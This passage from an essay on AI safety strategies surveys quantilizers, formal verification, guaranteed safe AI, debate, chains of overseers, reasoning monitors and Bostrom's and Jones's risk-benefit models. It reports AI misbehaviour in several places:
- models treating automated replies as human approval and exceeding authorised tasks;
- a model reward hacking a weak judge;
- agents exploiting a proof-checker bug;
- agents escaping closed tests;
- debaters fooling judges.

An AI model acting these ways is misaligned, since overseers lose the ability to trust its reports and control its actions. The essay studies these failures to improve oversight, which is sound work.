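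*AI Safety* therefore treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system. An agent might propose installing a software patch, and the Predictor would forecast what could go wrong. Independent verification and operational controls would provide further checks. People could keep using agents, but the agents' goals would matter again, and safety would depend on whether the Predictor could catch a more capable agent's mistakes or tricks.

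**Progress and cost**

Nobody has yet shown a complete Scientist AI at the scale of today's leading models. The 2026 paper states what the step that labels claims and facts must achieve but gives no finished method for it. In July, LawZero, the Montreal non-profit behind the project, announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

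*AI and World Models* (2026) objects that the short-term plan uses neural networks for both the theories and the reasoning. Nobody has a usable theory of what goes on inside such networks, so nobody can prove general results about them. Bengio and colleagues partly avoid this objection by proving a result about the outcomes of training, but someone would still have to show that a real network meets the result's assumptions.

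It is unknown how much capability a safer design would lose. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most designs with built-in safety guarantees either avoid neural networks or differ greatly from the standard way of building leading models. Scientist AI would not use reinforcement learning from real-world results, which has driven much of the recent progress in coding and other long tasks. It might lose much less capability at forecasting or at judging between scientific theories, because those tasks are closer to what the Predictor learns to do.

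### Narrow superhuman systems

Unlike Scientist AI, narrow systems already exist and work. AlphaFold, for example, learned nothing about people, money or computer security, so it can't work out how to deceive anyone, and making it better at predicting protein structures wouldn't change that.

Such systems can bring very large benefits if people choose the right problems. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind use AI on "root node" problems, which hold up a lot of other research. One example is finding the shapes of proteins, which biologists need for work on almost every disease.

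Making a system narrow protects much less against misuse. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that they had changed a drug-design program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it listed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. The program had no goal of its own and did nothing but design molecules. Nobody made them, which would have required skill and materials, but the experiment shows that the same narrow capability can be used to design either medicines or poisons.

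Narrow systems also need plenty of the right data. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over half a century, and most scientific questions have no comparable dataset. General models make up for this by drawing on what they learned in other fields. Some mathematical proofs, for example, depend on carrying tools from one area of mathematics into another, which a system trained on a single area might never do.

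Microsoft has adopted a version of the narrow approach as company policy. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant very capable systems that mostly work on particular problems, stay within set limits and have little autonomy. He named medicine as an early aim. A few months earlier, Microsoft had reported a system that correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases. Twenty-one doctors averaged 20%, though they had to work without colleagues or reference books.

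The best version of that system ran on o3, a general model made by OpenAI. Microsoft used it for a narrow purpose, but the model could also write software and discuss politics. AlphaFold, by contrast, can't do anything outside its subject, whatever anyone tells it to do. Restricting how a general model is used can prevent accidents and casual misuse, but it wouldn't work if a thief copied the model or the model found a way around the restriction. A government that wanted to permit only narrow systems would therefore need to know what a model had learned as well as what its maker sold it for.

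A compromise is to build a general system that lacks particular dangerous knowledge. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, recommends choosing training data to leave this knowledge out and limiting what the system can look up. Luuk thinks this would preserve more of the system's usefulness than making it less intelligent. The approach is most promising for knowledge that comes from difficult experiments, because a capable system could rediscover a missing theorem by reasoning but would need a laboratory to rediscover how a particular virus behaves.

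### Limiting how hard a system searches

The safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way to make a planner less extreme without listing everything it mustn't do. Her 2016 paper defines a *quantilizer*, which looks for a good action among the kinds of things people ordinarily do, rather than for the best possible action.

Let P(a) be the probability that an ordinary person would choose action a. The quantilizer ranks the actions by how good it expects them to be and keeps the best ones, stopping when their probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to P. With q = 0.01, it draws from what it expects to be the best 1% of the person's choices.

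Because the quantilizer spreads its choice over a fraction q of the original probability, it makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before, and all other actions impossible. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, and

expected harm = Σ (new probability of a) × (harm from a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) × (harm from a)

The last sum is the expected harm from ordinary behaviour. With q = 0.01, expected harm is at most 100 times that. This bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds the designers never thought of, even if the system's measure of a good action is badly wrong.

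A quantilizer also avoids the weakness of the KL penalty. In the earlier example, a model under the penalty could raise the probability of a faulty reply from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise it only to one in ten billion.

But the same calculation also limits the benefit. If no plan has negative value, the quantilizer's plans are worth on average at most 1/q times as much as ordinary ones. Suppose one in ten million attempts by a mathematician would produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer would produce one in at most one of every 100,000 attempts. Lowering q raises this limit, but weakens the guarantee by the same factor.

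The trade-off is even worse if the quality of ordinary plans follows a bell curve, because as a quantilizer becomes more selective, the average quality of its plans rises slowly while the limit on harm rises quickly.

| q | Limit on expected harm, compared with ordinary plans | Average quality, in standard deviations above ordinary plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 2.7 |
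| 0.0001 | 10,000 times | 4.0 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 times | 4.9 |

Taylor proved that no other rule with the same guarantee against every kind of harm does better on average, so a cleverer version of the same idea wouldn't avoid this drawback.

Whether a hundredfold increase is acceptable depends on how dangerous people's ordinary plans are. If one ordinary plan in a million would cause a catastrophe, then at q = 0.01 the chance that the system's plan causes one is at most one in 10,000. A company that followed 1,000 such plans could face an almost 10% chance of catastrophe. The guarantee is much weaker if the system chooses each step of a plan separately. Over ten steps the factor is 100 to the tenth power, which gives no protection, so the system has to choose among whole plans.

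Developers often do something similar already, having a language model write several replies and keeping the one that scores highest. With 100 replies, this makes no reply more than 100 times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one. That limit is relative to the model's usual behaviour, so it is reassuring only if that behaviour was safe to begin with.

### Where the separation holds

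These cases suggest that design is easier to separate from danger than planning or action. AlphaFold does superhuman work without any information about people, and somebody else has to turn a design into a medicine. People could still misuse such a system, but a misaligned one would have very few ways to cause harm. Software is an exception, because a computer can put a model's design into action by running the program as soon as it is written.

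The useful and dangerous capabilities are harder to separate in planning. A planner that can get a medicine to millions of people has to understand money, politics and how people respond to persuasion, and it could use the same understanding to gain power. People can keep the final decision for themselves or limit the search, as a quantilizer does, but both measures help least with the plans furthest beyond what people could have devised.

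The useful and dangerous capabilities can hardly be separated when an AI acts, because both come from its ability to change the world without asking. People can only limit what the agent can reach. Luuk simulated agents searching for useful discoveries in a digital setting. A superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when ten of its steps had to wait for authorisation. He presents this as an argument for such controls, and it is a good one, but they would slow an honest user just as much. He also warns that his model is an illustration, not a description of real systems.

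How well a separation survives commercial pressure depends largely on how long human approval takes compared with the work. An hour's approval adds less than 1% to a week-long laboratory test but makes a five-minute software repair take 13 times as long. The pressure to remove people is therefore strongest in software, which is also where AI has become dangerous fastest. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post said he usually writes a program that answers a question, then lets it act with as little human input as possible once it answers reliably.

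Genewein and colleagues expect the pressure to grow as AI does more of the work, because the tasks left to people would become the bottlenecks. Approval can also become a formality without anyone deciding to abolish it. When GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in AISI's tests, it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

Companies don't always give in to this pressure. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model tended to exceed its authorised task without checking back. In reply to the objection that people would build agents in a race for power, Karnofsky argued that anyone reckless enough to do that would ignore every other safety method too, so the remedy is to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

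If a rule required every company to keep people involved, none would lose customers by doing so. Medicine already works this way. A drug company can't overtake its rivals by skipping trials, because none of them may sell an untested drug. Such a rule would be harder to enforce for AI agents, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the approval step.

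## Whether people can check work they could not have done

An approval step protects people only if the approver can tell good work from bad. A superintelligence would often produce work that no person could have produced. People might still be able to check it, because checking work is sometimes far easier than producing it.

### Why checking can be easier

The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions, but checking the answer, 89 and 97, takes only one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the primes. Multiplying two 100-digit primes takes about 10,000 single-digit multiplications, while finding them by trying every prime would take more divisions than there are atoms in the observable universe. Faster methods exist, but none is nearly as fast as multiplication. Similarly, a child can check the rows, columns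 and boxes of a sudoku that took an expert an hour to solve.

In both cases the answer contains the evidence that it is right, but a claim that something is absent usually doesn't. To confirm that a program has no security holes, a checker must rule out every possible hole, including kinds that nobody has thought of. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT. Testers examined it in detail for several months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day.

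A claim that one option is the best is also hard to check. Anyone who knows the rules can confirm that a chess move is legal, but judging whether it is the best move takes about as much skill as finding it.

A correct answer may not show that an AI did the analysis a problem was meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines AI solutions to difficult science problems and finds that some reach the answer by a shortcut, such as narrowing down a number by repeated halving. Every step of such a solution may still be correct. A program that looked for faulty steps was a poor detector of shortcuts, because only about 42% of the solutions it flagged contained one. AI judges also missed shortcuts in problems too hard for them to solve, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on weaker systems to check stronger ones.

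### How Lean gives assurance

A proof in Lean is a long chain of small steps, each of which applies one of a fixed set of rules. A program called the kernel reads the chain and rejects it if any step breaks a rule. The check is the same whether the prover was brilliant, dishonest or lucky. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can be enough for a basic proof checker. People can read all of that code, but they can't read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof.

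The checkers of that proof also guarded against sabotage. Mint reports that they worked on an inert export, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with the checking. Nobody suspected such code, but the precaution would matter if a system had a reason to cheat.

Hindustan Times pointed out that the kernel can't confirm that the claim at the top of the file is the famous problem. Translation into Lean can go wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, Lean's mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0, and for natural numbers it defines 3 − 5 as 0. A careless translator could therefore turn a hard question into a trivial one, and the kernel would accept the trivial proof.

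People had settled the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof appeared. Loeffler and Stoll published a formal version sixteen months earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's definition, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The article adds that the "generalised" hypothesis in the proof covers only Dirichlet L-functions, not every family of functions for which mathematicians expect the same pattern. A reader would have to look at the statement itself to learn of this limit.

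This kind of checking used to take a lot of work. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked specialists to check one of his proofs by computer, because nobody else knew the subject well enough to referee it. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that they needed half a year, and quotes the mathematician Floris van Doorn as saying that a single page of a textbook proof could take days or weeks to translate. AI systems now do much of this translation, so it limits people less than it did, though they still have to find a statement worth proving.

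### A bridge, a drug, a plan and an action

Lean's guarantee depends on a precise definition of success and exact rules for deciding what follows from what, and people often have neither outside mathematics.

| Work to check | What success would mean | How well people can predict the result |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge | It carries stated loads for a century | Well, because steel and gravity behave the same everywhere |
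| A drug | It helps patients more than it harms them | Partly, because bodies differ and some harms are rare |
| A ten-year plan for a country | People disagree, and may change their minds | Poorly, because people react to the plan |
| An action in progress | It stays within what its owner would allow | Well for the next step, worse for later ones |

Bridges show how much a good theory can help. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A deeper understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Drugs are harder, because even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic without measurements of human cells.

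While an agent is still acting, the checker has no finished work to inspect. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a way to supervise an agent while it works, with a formal guarantee. It uses conformal methods, which set a threshold from past cases. Suppose a company has risk scores for 999 actions that turned out to be harmful, and it blocks any new action that scores at least as high as the tenth lowest of them. The chance that the next harmful action gets through is then at most 1%. But the guarantee holds only if the new action comes from the same mixture of cases as the old ones. A much more capable agent might cause a kind of harm that the past cases don't include.

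### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Bengio, Russell and Omohundro, want developers to give guarantees for AI systems much as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear plants. Their approach has three components:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a **safety specification**, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
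- a **verifier**, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires the chance of a sequence helping someone to make a pathogen to stay below a set limit. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the verifier checks each sequence before the machine may make it. Nobody needs to understand the AI system that designs the sequences, because the machine makes only those that pass the check.

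The strength of the guarantee depends on the world model, the specification and the verifier. The weakest useful world model in the ranking is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. Better ones include causal models that experts have fully audited and models that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of judges to a complete account of everything people want. Verification methods range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read, and only the top three of the eleven levels of verification give a strong guarantee.

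They also require that a system be able to fully satisfy its specification. A planner that must keep the yearly risk of a flood below 1 in 10,000 can stop once it has done so, whereas one that must make the risk as low as possible has to keep going and might end up moving everyone out of the valley. Having a stopping point reduces the over-optimization behind Goodhart's law, but people still have to define "harm" well enough that a plan can't meet the specification and still hurt them.

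**The objection that the world is too complex**

Nobody has an adequate model of human biology, let alone of society, so a proof about a model may be a poor guide to what will really happen. Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies to this objection.

They first say that the model should include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error per day, the guarantee is 74% for a month but under 3% for a year. To be 99% sure of a ten-year plan, people would need a model with a daily chance of error below about one in 360,000. The formula accounts for uncertainty, but it also shows that a proof gives little assurance about long plans in poorly understood fields.

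They also argue that an AI system could endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. I would not give this reply much weight on its own, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI system, in a form that people can't read.

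Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. This is a good reason to prefer explicit models when they are available, but it doesn't show that the models will be good enough.

They suggest modelling people's behaviour by listing everything people might do, without assigning probabilities, so that the verifier has to find the system safe in every case. That could work for a delivery robot, which can stop whichever way a pedestrian steps. It would fail for a tax reform that must leave nobody worse off, because no reform could meet that requirement for every way millions of people might respond.

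**Work since 2024**

Later work has mostly aimed at guarantees for smaller parts of a system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a priority, but says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) warns that formal verification scales badly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore recommends verifying how a machine represents and uses an AI model's outputs, rather than the whole model. For example, an engineer might prove that a crane never lifts more than its limit, whatever commands the model outputs.

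Computer security looks like the most promising use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that AI coding agents will make formal verification affordable for much of the infrastructure that AI runs on. Engineers could then prove, for example, that an agent can't reach systems that aren't on an approved list. They would only have to specify how the computers should behave, which is much easier than specifying a good outcome for society.

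*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the limits on complete verification are fundamental, not merely practical. But a company doesn't need a method that recognises every safe plan. It can reject any plan without a valid proof, as Lean does, although it would lose the good plans that nobody can prove safe.

### Debate

When no proof is available, people may still be able to judge an argument. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, who may be a person, picks the winner. Debate is the best-known form of scalable oversight, the set of methods by which weaker overseers judge the work of stronger systems. The hope is that a judge who could never have found a mistake can recognise it once the opposing system points it out.

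In theory, this greatly extends what a judge can check. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a version in which one system makes a series of claims about a long computation and the other stops it at a claim it disputes. The judge rules only on that claim, yet can oversee computations too long for the judge to carry out. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for a very broad class of problems, the amount of a debate that a judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Going from a thousand bits of input to a million would therefore only double the judge's reading.

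These results assume that somebody can find the faulty claim. A dishonest debater might split its argument into thousands of plausible steps, at least one of them false, so that even an equally capable opponent couldn't tell which. Researchers have worked out conditions under which debate still works against such arguments, but it is unclear how often real disputes would meet those conditions.

**Experiments with people**

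Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent test on people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose scientific and technological topics that few people know well, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

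After one debate, the share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Debate therefore seems to correct some false beliefs, but the judges still did badly. The 57.6% corresponds to 53 correct answers out of 92, and guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

A weighted vote among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But groups can also make judgments worse. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those who were right but outnumbered gave in more often than those who were wrong and outnumbered. The pattern reversed when the judges were different models, which suggests that a panel of identical copies is less reliable than a panel of different models.

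Results for single AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Superhuman debaters would easily meet that condition, but they would also be better at misleading the judge.

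*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who use AI usually decide whether to accept one model's answer, like a judge with a single adviser, rather than hearing a debate. In earlier experiments, judges with a single adviser were less accurate than judges of debates, often because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

**Debate as training**

Developers could also use debate to train models, which would affect every answer a model gives. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind by training a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model gradually learned to get wrong answers approved, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution before the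 judge decided, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy held up as training continued, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop.

The critic worked under a strict word limit, because without one it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will fool the judge unless developers restrict them. A similar experiment by another group made solutions more accurate, but its critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Both groups could measure their success only because mathematics problems have known answers. Nobody has yet shown that the method works where judges most need help, such as in assessing a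 medical strategy or a policy.

### Chains of overseers

If people can't oversee a superintelligence directly, they might oversee a system slightly stronger than themselves, use it to oversee a stronger one, and so on. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a chain would work. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop or see through an opponent. They measured skill at the games with Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points makes a player a ten-to-one favourite. They measured general ability using ratings from a public site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

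For an opponent 400 points above the guard in general ability, they calculated the chance of success with the best number of intermediate steps.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is defending the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players by discussion and vote | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
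| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right half the time, so the 51.7% success rate in debate is barely better than chance, even though it looks like the exception. Success rates fell further against stronger opponents.

Intermediate steps help when guards have a natural advantage. Suppose a guard would have a 600-point lead over an opponent of equal general ability, but has to oversee one 1,000 points above it. In a single step, the guard is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With five equal steps, each guard oversees an opponent only 200 points above it, so it is 400 points ahead and succeeds 91% of the time. All five succeed about 62% of the time (0.91⁵). Adding many more steps lowers the overall success rate again, because every step is another chance to fail. If guards have no natural advantage, one step is best.

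These numbers don't predict what would happen with a real superintelligence. The models were playing roles in simple games, and the hidden flaws were often obvious to people. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although a guard that has been fooled may pass the fault to every later guard. The calculation still sets a useful standard. If each new generation of AI brought a 1% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control would fall to half after 69 generations. Engels and colleagues compare this with aviation and nuclear power, where regulators set numerical limits on failure.

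### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. An overseer who reads it may learn what a model is trying to do before it acts, which is useful when the result would be hard to judge. AISI read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and learned that the model sometimes suspected it was getting automated replies.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that the written reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor. Even a decline that looks modest can matter a lot. If the share of serious misconduct that a monitor catches falls from 95% to 80%, the share it misses rises fourfold, from 5% to 20%. Reasoning that is harder to monitor makes bad aims harder to detect, though it isn't evidence that the model has them. Developers then have to rely more on checking results and limiting what the model can access, and checking results gets harder as the work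 moves beyond what people could have done themselves.

### When feedback runs out

Developers need to judge a system's work to improve it as well as to approve it. Genewein and colleagues call the difficulty of doing this the evaluation problem. Current AI systems already get near-perfect scores on tests quickly, and once systems surpass human level, developers could no longer compare their answers with those of experts, or at least not fast enough. Training might then stall, or it might keep rewarding mistakes that the evaluators can't see.

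AI judges don't obviously solve this problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* reports that when three of them looked for shortcuts in the same 300 solutions, two flagged about 26% and the third flagged 46%. A developer who didn't already know the right figure would have trouble deciding which to believe.

Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways forward. AI systems could create new tests, for instance by setting problems for one another, though nobody knows how to build a practical set that measures general ability. Developers could also give systems open-ended goals, such as scientific progress, but results would arrive slowly and irregularly. *ASI-Bench* (2026), a collection of research problems meant to measure progress towards superintelligence, concedes that no fixed benchmark can cover everything that matters.

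In a case study that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some of the others denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. They had no power to punish the cheats or call in the experimenters, and the researchers think such powers could have stopped the cheating. Real institutions of this kind would also need protection against agents that collude or sway one another.

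A shortage of feedback would probably slow progress least in mathematics and coding, where programs can check the answers. A system might therefore become superhuman at breaking into computers before anyone could tell whether its advice on running a country was good.

### Testing in stages

People can also try a plan on a small scale and expand it if nothing goes wrong. This doesn't require an accurate theory, but ruling out rare failures takes a lot of evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That conclusion is generous, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of passing the test. Being 95% sure would take about three million miles. The result might also no longer hold if other drivers began to behave more aggressively around such cars.

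Late effects are harder to catch. Suppose a treatment causes serious illness after four years, and its maker starts with 100 patients and expands tenfold every year. By the time the first patients fall ill, a million people will have had the treatment. If the maker instead waited four years before the first expansion, only 100 people would have had it. So unless researchers have a proven early sign of the harm, each stage has to last at least as long as the harm takes to appear, which brings back the delay that a superintelligent designer was supposed to remove.

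A ten-year plan can be tested early if its designer has to forecast what people should observe after six months, a year and two years. A wrong forecast is a reason to stop, but a correct one is reassuring only if a bad plan would have produced different results by that date. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or hand over to a safe backup. They also suggest monitoring it for signs that the world model is wrong. These measures keep mistakes small as long as somebody can still reverse them.

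Staged testing is weakest when even the smallest stage could be irreversible. A single release of an engineered microbe that spreads is already a full-scale trial. Researchers could test a version that can't reproduce. They would learn whether it does its job and whether it harms the animals that encounter it, but not how far the real one would spread. An AI system poses a similar problem if it might behave well only until it is strong enough to resist correction.

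## How much risk the benefits could justify

Each year spent testing a superintelligence delays any benefits it could bring, and about 62 million people die each year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much danger would be worth accepting to have those benefits sooner. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during an operation but will soon die without one. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play stays safe.

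In the paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. On that basis, he recommends moving quickly until the capability exists, then pausing briefly before using it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). The advice shocked some readers because he had spent much of his career warning about human extinction.

### The break-even sum

Suppose people now alive can expect L0 more years on average if nobody ever builds the system, and L1 more if somebody builds it and it works. If it fails, which has probability p, everyone dies at once. Launching it then gives people (1 − p) × L1 years on average, which beats never launching if

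p < 1 − L0/L1

Bostrom sets L0 at 40, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For L1 he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year. At that constant rate, a person would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

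That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful system raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. If it added just four years, the limit would be 9%.

Discounting also lowers the limit. If people value a year of life 3% less for each year they have to wait for it, the value of their remaining life is 1/(yearly death rate + 0.03). This gives 18.2 discounted years without the system and 32.6 with it, so the limit falls from 97% to 44%. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to a choice between launching now and never launching.

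| What a successful launch brings | Discount rate | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 more years | 0% | 97% |
| 60 more years | 0% | 33% |
| 1,400 more years | 3% | 44% |
| 60 more years | 3% | 15% |
| 1,400 more years, each twice as good | 3% | 72% |
| The same, if doubling a life makes it only 1.67 times as valuable | 3% | 61% |

People also differ widely from the average. If success gave everyone 20 extra years, a child with 75 years left should accept a risk of up to 21%, and an 80-year-old with eight years left up to 71%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. A policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore move faster.

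### What waiting buys

People can also launch later, when safety research has reduced the risk. In Bostrom's basic model the risk falls by a fixed fraction every year, while 2.5% of the people waiting die of other causes. Waiting pays until the risk has fallen to

p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Here m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. The table gives the best waiting times without discounting.

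| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

When safety research is very fast, it is soon finished. When it is very slow, people die waiting for almost no improvement, so launching at once can be the best choice in the model even with a 95% chance of catastrophe. Discounting future benefits matters most in the slow cases. For someone facing a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, a discount rate of 3% a year changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

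Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. By his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the true number is 62 million, or about 0.8% of people. The true rate is lower because most people now alive are young enough to have decades left. With that rate, the eight-month wait in the table becomes roughly ten years.

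A more detailed version of the model supports the advice to pause late. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once the actual system exists, because researchers can examine it directly and use it to help them. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. In this version, the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years. In some cases, it is better to reach the capability sooner so that the rapid safety progress can begin.

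These gains depend on what researchers can learn from the system. In one calculation, Bostrom assumes that the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. He also assumes that a system with risk p fails a safety test with probability p. Passing one test would then lower the average risk to about 20%. But researchers would learn nothing from the pass if the system had recognised the test. The pause might not be safe either, since agents broke out of supposedly closed tests in 2026.

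### When extra consumption is worth less

Bostrom measures the benefits mainly in years of life, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones, who made the bottleneck estimates) starts from income. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asks what risk of extinction would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year.

How much risk the benefits could justify depends on a number called γ (gamma), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling.

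Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. In his simplest model, society should keep using the AI until that multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, it should stop when the multiple reaches 10. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk reaches 33%. If γ is 2, the value of life rises much faster with income, so society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. With a yearly risk of 2%, society shouldn't start using the AI, because the stopping point is a multiple of 5 and the multiple is already about 6.

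In a second model, people face the whole risk on the day they adopt the AI. The working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) gives these cut-offs, except those in the row for 1.5, which follow from the same formula.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

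The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* puts people's measured risk aversion (γ) at around 1.5. At that value or above, wealth alone justifies only a fairly small gamble, and it hardly matters whether the wealth is large or infinite. Longer lives justify a much bigger gamble, because people would then be risking years of life to gain more years of life.

Jones and Bostrom agree more on this point than their headline figures suggest. With Jones's discounting, halving the death rate raises the value of remaining life from 50 discounted years to about 67. By Bostrom's break-even calculation, that gain alone justifies a risk of 25%, which is most of the figure in the last column when γ is 2 or 3. The gap between 97% and 25% comes from their different assumptions about how much longer people would live and how much to discount the extra years.

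Even if the benefits of AI justify accepting some risk, there is still a case for spending money to reduce it. In the slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that Americans' usual valuation of safety implies paying $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, more than a year's economic output per person. Across simulations with a wide range of assumptions, the best level of spending on reducing AI risk averaged 8% of GDP, even with no weight on future generations. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it.

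### What the sum leaves out

The most common objection is that Bostrom's calculation leaves out people not yet born. If humanity could last another ten million years, a ten-year delay would lose a millionth of its future, and would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.0001 percentage points. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accepts that Bostrom states the new paper's limits openly, but holds him responsible for publishing this half of the analysis and postponing the other.

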